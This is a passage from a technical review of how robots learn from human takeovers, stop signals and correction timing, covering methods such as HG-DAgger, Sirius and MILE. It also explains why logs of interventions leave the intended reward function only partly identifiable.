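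This teaches the car about dangerous states it never entered, but it uses actions chosen at an earlier moment. Steering left may be correct at first but wrong four steps later, when the car is closer to the kerb. Looking further ahead covers more of the states the car will visit but makes the preferences assigned to them less accurate, and Cai and colleagues prove a bound that reflects this trade-off. In their driving simulator, four steps worked best. With human supervisors and 10,000 training steps, the car reached its destination in 76 percent of tests, compared with 46 percent for an earlier proxy value method, and needed 2,900 human-controlled steps instead of 4,900. They did not test the method on a physical vehicle.

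*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids borrowing actions. The operator wears a headset that shows the arm's planned movement in the workspace. During a takeover, the policy keeps proposing movements without carrying them out. Each proposal the operator overrides is paired, as the rejected option, with what the arm actually did from the same position over the next second and a half. *TakeAD* (2025) combines the two approaches for self-driving cars by training the policy first to imitate expert takeovers and then on those takeovers as preferences.

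### When a takeover only shows a recovery

All these methods use the supervisor's actions as examples of good behaviour, but a takeover usually begins in a state that the system should have avoided. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) describes a robot that veers off its path and heads for a tree. The robot learns how to avoid the crash but not how to stay on the path, like the car that copies a safety driver's last-moment braking. In one of the paper's driving experiments, a supervisor braked at a roundabout to avoid hitting another vehicle. The braking might not have been necessary if the car had approached properly.

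Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of late takeovers by training a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger on three datasets of equal size. The average reward was 4,165 when the expert intervened promptly, 3,714 with moderate delays and 3,343 with long ones. Peng and colleagues observed a related failure in their corridor, where a behaviour-cloned robot made emergency stops where it had no reason to stop. They suspect it had learned to associate stopping with irrelevant details in the images, such as the lighting.

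Inferring a reward should help because one objective can explain both an emergency stop and ordinary driving. A supervisor who wants to make progress without hitting anyone will brake hard when a car pulls out and drive on when the road is clear. But braking alone doesn't distinguish this objective from a preference for low speed. The learner also needs examples of ordinary driving, which MEReQ gets from the old policy and the approved stretches.

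MEReQ's gradient estimate can still confuse recovery with the goal. It compares each takeover with average feature counts from whole runs of the current policy, whereas an exact calculation could compare it with other paths from the same starting state. Suppose a takeover begins in the left-hand lane and lasts eight steps, two in the left lane, two in the middle and four on the right. If these lanes score 0, 0.5 and 1, the takeover averages 0.63. If the current policy averages 0.8, the gradient lowers the weight on the right-hand lane, even though the supervisor took over to move the car there. Adding 72 approved steps that average 0.85 raises the combined average to 0.83, so the gradient correctly raises the weight. The good results on the highway suggest that this error is manageable, but it should grow as the policy improves and the remaining takeovers consist mostly of recovery.

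The best evidence that robots learn recovery as a habit comes from Jiang and colleagues, who trained separate HG-DAgger policies on two kinds of takeover. Operators made reactive takeovers after watching the arm go wrong or start to, and early ones after the headset showed a mistake coming. Over 120 successful attempts with each kind of data, the policies trained on reactive takeovers made 214 recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong, compared with 21 for those trained on early takeovers.

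However, early takeovers did not reliably make HG-DAgger more successful. Compared with reactive takeovers, they raised the success rate from 20 to 36 percent on a task with a lemon and a drawer, but lowered it from 48 to 40 percent on towel folding. Mixing both kinds worked better than using either alone on all four tasks. An arm that will still make mistakes benefits from knowing how to recover, even if it sometimes does so at the wrong time. But with preference training, the same mixture reduced success to between 0 and 20 percent. A learner that ranks the supervisor's movement above the robot's may therefore be more sensitive to what the takeovers show than one that only copies them.

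Zhu and colleagues keep the late takeovers but use them mainly as evidence about the driving that came before. After each one, the supervisor rates how late it was on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to a crash that had already happened. The learner compares short stretches of driving. If one stretch provoked a takeover and another did not, and the supervisor was at least as tolerant during the first, the first must have been worse. These comparisons train a cost function, which the policy minimises while also copying the supervisor.

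On a simulated highway with human supervisors, this car crashed or left the road in 34 percent of runs, compared with 85 percent for HG-DAgger, and drove almost twice as far. With rougher estimates of the delay, its failure rate rose to 58 percent. The car needed a second training signal in addition to the comparisons, which penalized actions more the further they were from the supervisor's own. When Zhu and colleagues removed this second signal, the car failed in 99 percent of runs.

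## What timing and non-intervention reveal

Most steps in a robot's log are autonomous and uninterrupted. A supervisor who watches the delivery robot and doesn't press the button has presumably seen nothing bad enough to act on, so non-intervention is also evidence about the objective. In the earlier example with two candidate objectives and β = 1, non-intervention lowered the probability that wet floors matter from 0.5 to about 0.05.

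This assumes that the supervisor was watching. If they watch half the time, non-intervention lowers the probability only to 0.36, and if they watch a tenth of the time, only to 0.48. A stop is as informative as before, because someone who presses the button in response to the robot must have been watching it. Inattention makes stops rarer by the same factor under both objectives, so the factor cancels in the likelihood ratio.

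Frequent logging can make the problem worse. If a robot logs ten steps a second and its supervisor spends five seconds answering a colleague's question, the robot records fifty non-interventions. A learner that treats these as independent decisions will count one lapse of attention as fifty approvals.

### Separating acceptable from unacceptable actions

*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) uses both interventions and non-interventions as constraints on what the robot learns. It assumes that the supervisor considers some actions good enough in each state. The supervisor lets the robot continue while it takes these actions, even ones the supervisor would not have chosen, and takes over as soon as it does anything else.

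The robot learns a score *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action in each state. The score is a cost, so lower is better, and a fixed value *B* separates acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. A run that ends in a takeover supplies three kinds of constraint:

- *Q*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *B* for the early steps, which the supervisor let pass
- *Q*(*s*, *a*) > *B* for the last steps before the takeover
- *Q*(*s*, *a*) < *Q*(*s*, *a*′) for each action *a* the supervisor took, compared with every other action *a*′ in that state

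The value of *B* is arbitrary, and Spencer and colleagues set it to 0. Training penalises each violation by its size. The penalty is 0.4 if the robot gives a score of 0.4 to a step the supervisor let pass, and 0.3 if it gives −0.3 to a step just before a takeover. The supervisor's own actions have to score lower than the alternatives, but not necessarily below *B*, because a takeover often starts in a state where every action is bad.

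The result is a boundary between good enough and not good enough. In a longer version of the paper, *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), Spencer and colleagues explain that the score is not a Q-value in the usual sense, since it doesn't add up rewards over time. If a supervisor lets the delivery robot take both a shortcut and a detour, the constraints put both below *B* but don't rank them. Spencer and colleagues accept this limit deliberately, because learning the best action everywhere would require asking the supervisor everywhere, while a robot that only has to be good enough can learn from much less.

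The method was tested on a one-tenth-scale model car that had to drive round a track without hitting anything. The car chose among 64 short manoeuvres using features such as the curvature of its path and its distance from the nearest obstacle. With a human supervisor, the new method learned to avoid collisions on a sharp right turn after 311 steps of human control and 1,120 steps in total. HG-DAgger, which learns only from the supervisor's actions, needed 223 and 560. But its steering stayed jerky, with a score of 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for the new method and 0.0114 for the human driver. HG-DAgger had learned mostly from abrupt recoveries, while the new method also used the stretches that the supervisor let pass, which contained examples of smooth driving. Using non-interventions saved human effort in simulation, where the new method needed fewer steps than HG-DAgger, but not on the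 real turn.

They also proved that the constraints from the robot's own steps can be enough to learn from. A supervisor with only a stop button can therefore teach the robot to stay within the acceptable region, if some policy available to the robot can do so. A robot that only imitates recoveries has no such guarantee, because it may recover perfectly and still keep getting into situations it must recover from.

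In simulation, the car learned best from a moderately tolerant supervisor. A very strict supervisor was nearly always in control, so the car made few mistakes to learn from. A very tolerant one rarely intervened, so the car got neither corrections nor demonstrations. In a simulated racing game, Spencer and colleagues used a supervisor that often gave very different scores to states that looked alike, and the car's performance levelled off early. Inconsistent scoring makes the constraints conflict, because almost the same action appears on both sides of the boundary.

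### How far back to assign blame

Someone has to decide how many of the steps before a takeover count as bad. Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 as bad because their car planned 15 steps ahead, so a mistake had usually been in its plan for that long.

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) also chose 15 steps in *Robot Learning on the Job*, but for a different reason. Their operator took about two seconds to react, and the robot arm carried out roughly 15 actions in that time. A faster robot or a slower supervisor would require a different number.

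The Sirius system trains a robot to imitate logged actions, weighting some more than others. It sorts the log into demonstrations, ordinary autonomous steps, steps just before a takeover, and the takeovers themselves. Each class's weight is its desired share of the training data divided by its actual share. Takeovers get a desired share of one half, steps just before a takeover get zero, and demonstrations keep their actual share.

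Suppose a log is 10 percent demonstrations, 75 percent ordinary steps, 5 percent steps just before takeovers and 10 percent takeovers. The ordinary steps must then make up 40 percent of the training data, so each gets a weight of 0.53, while each takeover step gets a weight of 5. Steps just before takeovers get zero weight, so the arm stops copying what it did there but doesn't learn to avoid it.

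Liu and colleagues report that Sirius raised success rates over the best earlier methods by 8 percent in simulation and 27 percent on a real arm. In two simulated assembly tasks, performance fell when they treated the steps before takeovers as ordinary ones, or when takeovers made up much more or much less than half of the training data. They also turned the same timing information into a reward, with +0.25 for a takeover step and −0.25 for a step just before one, but the reinforcement learning method trained with it did much worse. Each task had only one human operator, so the two-second delay and the choice of weights may not suit other people.

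To test the effect of limited computer memory, Liu and colleagues capped the stored data at 500 runs and discarded those with the fewest interventions first. The robot did at least as well as it had with more than 3,000 runs on one task and more than 1,600 on the other. This is only rough evidence, but once a robot has a few hundred varied runs, another uninterrupted run seems to add very little.

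Sirius treats every ordinary step as something to imitate, though with less weight than interventions. This is a strong assumption about non-intervention, since a supervisor may tolerate a clumsy movement without wanting the robot to repeat it. MEReQ makes a similar assumption when it uses approved stretches as evidence about the reward.

### MILE and the intervention threshold

*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models the decision to intervene instead of choosing weights for the results of that decision. In its example, a household robot moves quickly toward a jar on the edge of a countertop. A person is more likely to step in if they expect the robot to hit the jar, and more likely still if the jar is glass instead of plastic. The decision therefore depends on what the person thinks the robot will do and how bad that would be.

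In MILE (Model-based Intervention Learning), the supervisor first considers the action *a* that they would take themselves. The model uses the Boltzmann formula for this choice. The supervisor then compares the value of their own action with the average value of what they expect the robot to do. They have to rely on an expectation because they must decide before they see the robot's next action. They intervene if the gap is large enough to justify the effort:

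P(intervene | *s*, *a*) = Φ(*Q*(*s*, *a*) − E[*Q*(*s*, *a*′)] − *c*)

Here *a*′ is an action the supervisor expects from the robot, and E averages over these expectations. The intervention threshold *c* is the gap at which the supervisor has a 50% chance of intervening. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability (Φ(−2) is 0.02, Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(2) is 0.98). This is called a probit model. Averaging over the actions the supervisor might have preferred gives the overall chance of an intervention in that state.

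*RLIF*'s simulated supervisor also had a threshold, but it had access to the robot's actual action and intervened with one of only two probabilities. In MILE, the probability rises smoothly with the gap, so a serious mistake is more likely to trigger an intervention than a slight one.

Suppose the delivery robot is about to drive into the water and the supervisor expects it to. If wet floors matter, the supervisor would steer away, and the gap is 3. If only speed matters, the supervisor would also drive straight on, and the gap is 0. The two objectives are equally likely beforehand, and under each one the supervisor prefers a single action.

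| Threshold *c* | Chance of non-intervention if wet floors matter | Chance of non-intervention if only speed matters | Probability that wet floors matter after non-intervention | Probability that wet floors matter after an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.003 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.33 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 0.98 | Almost 1 | 0.49 | Almost 1 |

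Like the earlier penalty for pressing the stop button, a higher threshold makes a stop stronger evidence and non-intervention weaker evidence. With a threshold of 1, non-intervention is close to approval, but with a threshold of 5, both supervisors would almost certainly have done nothing, so non-intervention hardly moves the probability from 0.5.

A robot that assumes the wrong threshold can badly misjudge what the supervisor cares about. Suppose the supervisor's threshold is 5 but the robot assumes it is 1. After three independent non-interventions at puddles, the robot will put the probability that wet floors matter at about 0.00002, when it should be 0.48. The supervisor may not have intervened only because the joystick was too far away. The robot can't easily detect its mistake from the log, because a high threshold and a mild dislike of water lead to much the same behaviour.

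How much can be inferred from non-intervention also depends on what the supervisor expects the robot to do. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the supervisor thinks the robot has a 40 percent chance of entering the water and a 60 percent chance of taking an equally quick dry route. If wet floors matter, the expected gap is 1.2 instead of 3, and the supervisor does nothing with probability 0.42. Non-intervention then lowers the probability that wet floors matter only to 0.33, rather than to 0.03.

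### Learning both networks from the log

The robot is not given the supervisor's values or expectations, so Korkmaz and Bıyık train a neural network for each. The first is the policy the robot will eventually use, and it stands in for the supervisor's way of acting. The second represents the supervisor's mental model of the robot.

The system does not need to estimate *Q* separately. As in MEReQ, the logarithms of a policy's probabilities give its Q-values up to a constant in each state, and the constant cancels when the model compares two actions, so the system can calculate the chance of an intervention from the two networks alone. For tasks with continuous movements, training weights two errors equally. One is the model's error in predicting, at every step, whether the supervisor would intervene, and it adjusts both networks. The other is the policy's error in predicting the supervisor's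 actions during takeovers, and it adjusts only the policy. The system discards the mental model after training.

Non-intervention thus affects the policy without serving as a demonstration. If the policy implies that a supervisor would surely have stepped in at some point and nobody did, training adjusts one or both networks to make the lack of an intervention more probable. Sirius would instead copy the robot's action at that point.

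Korkmaz and Bıyık compared MILE with five other methods on four simulated tasks. MILE learned from 15 episodes, and they trained each of the other methods until it had the same number of interventions as MILE. They kept interventions below 30 percent by adjusting *c*. MILE had the best results on two tasks and tied for the best on the other two. In a longer test, it matched the simulated supervisor's success rate within ten rounds of one episode each and then surpassed it. These results probably overstate MILE's performance, because the simulated supervisors used MILE's own formula to decide when to intervene.

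The test with a real arm didn't have this problem. The arm had to push an eight-sided block through a matching hole. Korkmaz and Bıyık had trained its starting policy on 120 demonstrations, but that policy could not complete the task. A person supervised three attempts in each round. After four rounds, or 12 attempts, MILE succeeded 80 percent of the time, while the imitation methods improved little.

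Ten participants then supervised the same arm and could take over whenever they liked. Each first watched three attempts to learn what to expect, and the researchers used the same attempts to initialise the mental model. The participants intervened at a rate of about 30 to 40 percent. MILE predicted their interventions better than a rule that always predicted none, which is easy to beat because it misses every intervention. It also did better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds without a model of the decision. Most participants rated the method's effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate.

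Korkmaz and Bıyık set the threshold *c* by hand for each task, from 3 for a simulated moon landing to 150 for pressing a button with a simulated arm, so it was not an estimate of anyone's effort. They also set the spread of the normal distribution, from 1 to 200, because the scale of the policies' log probabilities varied so much between tasks. A learner that calculated *c* from a supervisor's interventions would still have to distinguish reluctance to intervene from satisfaction with the robot.

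### Reactions to several steps

In MILE's model, the supervisor considers only the current state. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may wait to see whether a robot recovers before they take over. Zhu and colleagues saw their own supervisors do this, and also saw some who did not react in time and some who took over too late to prevent a crash.

To allow for such delays, Zhu and colleagues assume that the supervisor adds up the robot's errors over a recent stretch and intervenes when the total passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2 and the supervisor considers the last 30 steps. If the robot drives slightly too close to a wall, with an error of 0.05 per step, the total reaches only 1.5 and the supervisor does nothing. If the error is 0.1 per step, the supervisor intervenes after 21 steps. When the supervisor does nothing, we can therefore infer only that the total stayed below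 the threshold, not that each step was fine.

This is why their learner accounts for the supervisor's tolerance when comparing stretches. If an attentive supervisor with a threshold of 2 takes over in one stretch and a distracted supervisor with a threshold of 5 lets another pass, the second stretch could easily have been worse, so the learner draws no conclusion from the pair.

The real takeovers in *Q-OIL* suggest a different rule again. Eight people supervised a simulated arm and intervened when progress stalled, so *Q-OIL* uses a simulated supervisor that does the same. At each step, the supervisor checks how much the value of the situation has risen over a fixed number of recent steps. It intervenes with one probability if the rise is too small and with another if it is not. When this supervisor does nothing, the robot is probably making progress. Because it may not intervene after a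 single poor movement if the arm is still progressing overall, it is risky to label every uninterrupted step as acceptable.

The researchers ranked six learning methods by how well they did with this simulated supervisor, and the order exactly matched the one from tests with real people. Rankings from a supervisor that reacted to single bad actions, and from one that intervened at random, matched the human tests less closely. The result is encouraging, but six methods is few, and the researchers had tuned the rule on real interventions. They didn't include MILE's formula in this comparison.

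### What the moment of a correction says about the goal

A learner that can predict when people will step in can also use the timing of an intervention to infer what they want. Suppose the delivery robot drives past the door of one ward and the supervisor grabs it a second later. The parcel was probably meant for that ward, because the supervisor would have had little reason to act if it were meant for one further on. The learner can infer this before the supervisor has moved the robot.

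Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested this idea with data from 120 participants, covering 7,435 episodes and 3,585 corrections. Each participant supervised a robot arm as it put shapes into coloured holes. Sometimes the arm aimed slightly off target or at a hole of the wrong colour, and participants could push it at any time. The experimenters told them that the robot was learning and that they would earn a bonus for each success, but its movements were fixed in advance and everyone received the full bonus. The expected bonus gave participants a good reason to pay attention, which makes their timing more informative than that of a busy hospital supervisor.

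Wang and colleagues described the arm's movement with seven features:

- how closely its velocity matched a smooth path to the goal
- how far its position was from the next point on that path
- whether it was heading straight for the goal
- whether it was keeping a steady direction
- how clearly its movement revealed where it was going
- how far it was from the goal
- how efficient its route had been from one step to the next

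Boltzmann models of corrections often use the last of these as their only measure of optimality. A neural network used the features to predict the chance that a correction would have occurred by each moment.

The network given all seven features predicted which steps came after a correction better than the same kind of network given only the optimality feature. It also estimated the number of corrections more accurately. Its estimates of their timing were better too, except when the data contained only corrections from the first 70 percent of the arm's path. Removing optimality made predictions worse in most tests. Removing the distance to the goal improved them in most tests, so people may have been reacting more to how the arm moved than to how far it had left to go. Both networks were given the whole movement, so the comparison doesn't show how much people relied on what had happened earlier.

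To infer the goal, Wang and colleagues calculated how likely the correction's timing was under each possible goal and applied Bayes' rule. They combined this with an estimate based on where the person grabbed the arm and which way they first pushed it. For corrections in the first 90 percent of the arm's path, the combination located the goal more accurately than either source alone. When they included corrections from the last 10 percent, the combination was less accurate than the estimate from the grab and push. People often grabbed the arm close to the hole in these late corrections, so its position already indicated the goal.

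Timing didn't help at all once the learner knew where the person had let go, because participants usually released the arm almost exactly at the goal. It therefore helped only in the short time between the start and end of a correction, and only when the correction came fairly early. People often waited until the arm had nearly finished, and only 6.5 percent of the data came from corrections in the first 70 percent of the path. An early estimate could still let a robot begin helping before the person has finished pushing. But people tended to correct a robot sooner when it looked competent, so the same timing can mean different things with different robots.

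### Preferences before and after a correction

The goal in that study was only a location. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used some of the same data to estimate a value for each moment of the arm's movement. They selected 876 corrections from the first 90 percent of the path and turned each into a set of preferences about which of two moments or paths should have the higher value.

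Preferences from after the intervention compare the person's correction with what the robot had planned to do. The researchers compared the two paths both as wholes and step by step. Preferences from before the intervention depend on an assumption about why people step in. In one version, the value falls at every step until the person acts. In another, it rises to a peak and then falls, as it might if the arm started well and then drifted, so the learner has to estimate when the peak occurred. Neither version needs a cut-off such as the 15 steps used in Spencer et al. and Liu et al.

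The table shows results from the runs Wang and Fitzgerald used to choose their settings. The goal error is the KL divergence between the inferred goals and the true one, which is zero for a perfect match. The timing error is the average difference, in seconds, between the predicted and actual times of the correction.

| Preferences | Goal error | Timing error (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| After: correction better than plan, as whole paths | 0.703 | 1.12 |
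| After: correction better than plan, step by step | 0.073 | 1.18 |
| Before: value falls until the correction | 0.159 | 0.94 |
| Before: value rises, then falls | 0.239 | 1.11 |

Step-by-step preferences from after the intervention were best for finding the goal, and steadily falling values before it were best for predicting when the correction would come. This makes sense because a correction shows where the person wanted the arm to go, and the movement before it shows what made them act. Surprisingly, assuming steadily falling values worked better than assuming a peak, even though a peak sounds closer to how people judge a robot. Guessing where the peak was may have added more error than the extra realism removed.

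Wang and Fitzgerald then combined the best preferences of each kind by learning two separate value functions. In the final comparison, the combination had the lowest goal error, though it was not significantly better than either kind alone. It predicted the time of a correction about as well as the falling-value preferences did. The combination outperformed MILE on both tasks, but the researchers had adapted MILE to learn values instead of policies, so the results don't show how the original would have done.

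Shuffling the sequence of values that the learner used to predict a correction made its predictions significantly worse for five of the six methods. The exception learned only from step-by-step preferences after the intervention, so it had never learned from the movement that led up to it. This is good evidence that the way a robot's behaviour develops helps to predict when people will step in.

Most methods did about as well on participants whose corrections the learner had never seen. Only the goal error of the adapted MILE and the timing error of the step-by-step preferences became significantly worse. People seem to have judged the arm similarly enough for one value function to work for all of them, at least when they had the same task and incentive.

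The learner received the correct goal for each example, both during training and when predicting the time of a correction. A robot would not get this information from an ordinary log. All 876 examples contained a correction, so the learner had to predict when a person would intervene, but not whether they would. Neither study used its results to control a robot, so it remains unknown whether a robot that learned from the timing of its corrections would need fewer of them.

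## When the inferred objective matches the intended one

Suppose a robot knows the rule by which its supervisor decides to intervene, the supervisor never looks away, and the robot has an unlimited log from which it learns the exact probability of an intervention in every situation. The robot may still be unable to infer the intended objective, because different objectives can lead to exactly the same interventions. More data of the same kind can't distinguish these objectives, so it matters which ones the robot can confuse and whether confusing them does any harm.

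### Same reward, same ranking or same best behaviour

An inferred reward function could be identical to the intended one, differ but rank every possible behaviour in the same order, or agree only about which behaviour is best. If the delivery robot has three routes to a ward, for example, the inferred function could rank all three as intended or agree only on the best route.

| Route | Intended value | Candidate A | Candidate B |
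|---|---|---|---|
| Dry detour | 8 | 80 | 8 |
| Through the puddle | 5 | 50 | −20 |
| Down the stairs | −20 | −200 | 5 |

While the detour is open, the robot takes it under all three. If builders close the detour, candidate A sends the robot through the puddle, as the supervisor would want, but candidate B sends it down the stairs. The ranking also matters when a learner fails to find the best policy, as often happens in practice. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, suggest preserving the whole ranking for this reason.

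In the same building, the inferred reward function only needs to agree with the intended one about the best behaviour, provided the robot can find that behaviour and carry it out. That isn't enough in a new building or with new wheels, because two reward functions can rank every behaviour identically in one setting and differently in another. For transfer, the robot needs the intended reward function itself, apart from two differences that are usually harmless. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes the ranking. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step doesn't change it either, provided the robot runs for the same length of time whatever it does. If the robot can end the task by arriving, an extra point per step gives it a reason to take longer.

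Comparing two reward functions number by number is a poor test of whether the inferred objective matches the intended one. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that a reward function and a large multiple of it are far apart numerically but rank policies the same way, while a tiny reward function and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. They define a family of distances, called STARC metrics, that are zero exactly when the rankings agree. A small distance guarantees that optimising the wrong reward function loses little of the true reward, and a large one means that it could lose a lot. Calculating the distance requires knowing the true reward function, so these metrics are useful mainly in simulation.

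### What the threshold rule cannot reveal

In the threshold rule of Korkmaz and Bıyık, the supervisor intervenes when their own action is sufficiently better than what they expect the robot to do. With the noise in this decision written out as σ, the rule is

P(intervene | *s*, *a*) = Φ([*Q*(*s*, *a*) − E[*Q*(*s*, *a*′)] − *c*] / σ)

Multiplying *Q*, *c* and σ by the same number leaves this probability unchanged. The chance of an intervention is 0.98 if the gap in value is 3, the threshold 1 and the noise 1, and it is still 0.98 if they are 30, 10 and 10. A supervisor who cares ten times as much about water, finds using the joystick ten times as much trouble and decides ten times as erratically therefore leaves the same log. The supervisor's choice of their own action doesn't help determine the scale either, because dividing β by ten cancels the change there.

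The log does reveal the sizes of the gap and the threshold relative to the noise. If the noise is known to be 1, a gap of 3 with a threshold of 1 produces the same intervention rate at a single puddle as a gap of 5 with a threshold of 3. But on a dry corridor, where the supervisor would do what they expect the robot to do, the gap is zero. The supervisor would intervene needlessly there 16 percent of the time with a threshold of 1, and 0.1 percent of the time with a threshold of 3. The rate of needless interventions therefore shows how large the threshold is compared with the noise.

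The unknown scale of the inferred reward doesn't affect the robot's best route, but it matters when someone combines that reward with another quantity, such as 10 points per parcel, or weighs one supervisor's wishes against another's.

The rule also doesn't capture anything that depends only on the state. If *Q*(*s*, *a*) rises by some amount *f*(*s*) for every action, both *Q*-values in the rule rise by *f*(*s*) and their difference stays the same. The supervisor compares actions from the robot's current state, so their interventions can't show whether they think that state is a good one to be in.

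Features that always occur together cause a different problem. Suppose the hospital's floors are wet beside every glass wall and nowhere else. If the true weights are −3 for water and 0 for glass, the log is consistent with any pair of weights that sums to −3. These include 0 and −3, which puts the whole penalty on glass, and −10 and +7, which rewards glass and penalises water heavily. All of them produce the same behaviour in this hospital. In a building with dry glass corridors, the last pair would make the robot seek out those corridors.

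Finally, the supervisor can only react to behaviour they see or expect. If the robot has never approached the loading ramp and nobody expects it to, a log of stops is compatible with any reward for driving down it. This is risky because a robot that plans with its inferred reward picks whatever scores highest, and an option nobody has judged may score highest by accident.

### Potential shaping

The state-only term has a counterpart in the reward function. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the optimal policy stays the same if every move from state *s* to state *s*′ earns an additional

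γ*h*(*s*′) − *h*(*s*)

where *h*, the potential, can be any function of the state. This change is called potential shaping. Multiplying the rewards by a positive number is also safe. They proved that any other change might make the learned policy suboptimal unless one assumes more about the environment. The theorem is about reward functions, so it holds whatever data the robot learned from.

For example, let γ = 0.9, and let *h* be 10 in the lift and 0 in the lobby. Entering the lift from the lobby earns an extra 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and returning to the lobby earns an extra 0 − 10 = −10. The penalty comes one step later and is discounted by γ, so a round trip adds 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, even though someone reading the reward function would think that the robot prefers the lift.

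Skalse and colleagues show that shaping lowers every *Q*-value in a state by *h*(*s*). Because this shift depends only on the state, it does not change the result of the threshold rule.

Modeling a stop as a choice between halting and continuing gives slightly more information about *h*. Over a path of *n* steps, shaping adds a total of γⁿ*h*(*s*ₙ) − *h*(*s*₀). The halted and planned paths start in the same state but usually end in different ones, so the stop probability depends on *h*. With γ = 0.9, γⁿ is 0.59 after five steps but 0.005 after 50, so the effect nearly disappears in long tasks.

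Real supervisors' interventions may reveal even more. The takeovers in *Q-OIL* followed stalled or falling progress, measured as the change in the value of the robot's state over several steps. Shaping changes the values of different states by different amounts, so it would change when a supervisor who responds to progress intervenes. Some of the ambiguity may therefore come from the threshold rule rather than from the interventions themselves.

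### What the theorems cover

For a given environment and discount factor, Skalse and Abate prove exactly when two reward functions rank all policies identically and when they give the same best behaviour. The rankings are identical if and only if some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution turns one reward function into the other. Redistribution changes the rewards for the possible outcomes of an action while keeping their average the same.

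Agreement about the best behaviour allows far more freedom. Reward functions *r*₁ and *r*₂ have the same optimal policies if and only if there is some function ψ for which

E[*r*₂(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γψ(*s*′)] ≤ ψ(*s*)

in every state, with equality for exactly those actions that are optimal under *r*₁. In effect, ψ assigns new values to the states. The optimal actions must achieve those values, and every other action must fall short by some amount, however large or small. A penalty for water of 0.1 or 1,000 would do equally well if either keeps the robot on the detour.

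Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study what demonstrations can reveal. Their expert maximises reward plus a bonus, with weight λ, for keeping their actions random, which leads to a version of Boltzmann choice. Suppose the learner knows the environment, γ, λ and the expert's exact policy π, which gives every action some probability. For any function *v* of the state, exactly one reward function produces both the policy π and the values *v*:

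*r*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − γE[*v*(*s*′)]

Since *v* is arbitrary, one number per state remains undetermined. A building with 1,000 states and five actions in each has 5,000 rewards to infer. The policy determines 4,000 of them, and further demonstrations in that building cannot determine the other 1,000.

Skalse and colleagues derive similar results for several kinds of data, allowing the reward to depend on the outcome of an action as well.

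| Unlimited data | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| Policy of an expert who takes all the optimal actions and no others | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Policy of an expert who makes Boltzmann errors | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Boltzmann comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Boltzmann comparisons of whole runs | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and rewards for unreachable steps |
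| Error-free comparisons of any two stretches | Positive scaling and rewards for impossible steps, and in some environments everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |

A person who errs more often on close calls can reveal more than one who never errs, because their error rate shows how much better one option is, not just which one is better. For example, if halting a robot is worth 0 and two routes are worth +3 and +5, a perfect supervisor lets the robot take either route, so we can't tell which route is better. A Boltzmann supervisor with β = 1 mistakenly stops the robot on 4.7 percent of trips by the first route and 0.7 percent by the second.

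This depends heavily on unlimited data and requires the supervisor's errors to follow the Boltzmann formula exactly. To tell a route worth −30 from one worth −40, the robot would have to observe how often the supervisor mistakenly lets it continue, which happens about once in ten trillion trips for the −30 route.

None of the theorems in the table covers stops, but Skalse and colleagues also prove that anything computed from a quantity has all of that quantity's ambiguities. The threshold rule and the supervisor's choice of action both depend only on differences between *Q*-values in the same state, and those differences leave shaping and redistribution undetermined. Interventions that follow the rule therefore leave at least as much undetermined as Boltzmann demonstrations do.

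A theorem by Larian and colleagues does include stops. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features and that two environments share the same features and true weights. If two paths in the second environment can differ in their feature totals in a way that no combination of differences between paths in the first can reproduce, then some wrong set of weights fits all possible error-free feedback from the first environment but not the second. The glass walls are an example. In the first hospital, two paths that differ by 3 metres of water always differ by 3 metres of glass, so no feedback from the supervisor there can separate the two weights.

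### What removes the ambiguity

Adding a second environment helps most. One wet floor without a glass wall is enough to separate those two features, as long as someone watches the robot drive over it.

Cao and colleagues prove a more general result for demonstrations. Suppose two experts have the same reward function but different discount factors or environments. If the settings differ enough, the experts' policies determine the reward function up to an added constant. The settings differ enough if, whenever their shaping terms are equal for every state and action, at least one of the two potentials is constant.

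The lift shows why this works. The extra rewards of +9 and −10 cancel at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.5 a round trip is worth 9 − 0.5 × 10 = +4, so a robot that planned with them might ride up and down for no reason. If an expert with γ = 0.5 doesn't do this, we can rule out the extra rewards. A hospital can't easily change its supervisor's discount factor, so it would have to rely on different buildings. Cao and colleagues also warn that if the two settings are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward.

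Redistribution can also prevent transfer. Suppose the robot skids on half of its trips over wet tiles. Rewards of −2 for a clean crossing and −4 for a skid average −3, and so do rewards of 0 and −6. With new wheels that skid on only 10 percent of trips, the averages become −2.2 and −0.6. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for every action whose outcome probabilities change and any average reward one chooses, some reward function fits the old data and gives that average in the new environment. The result applies to any data computable from *Q*-values, so it also applies to the threshold rule. It doesn't apply if the reward depends only on the state and the action, because then there is nothing to redistribute.

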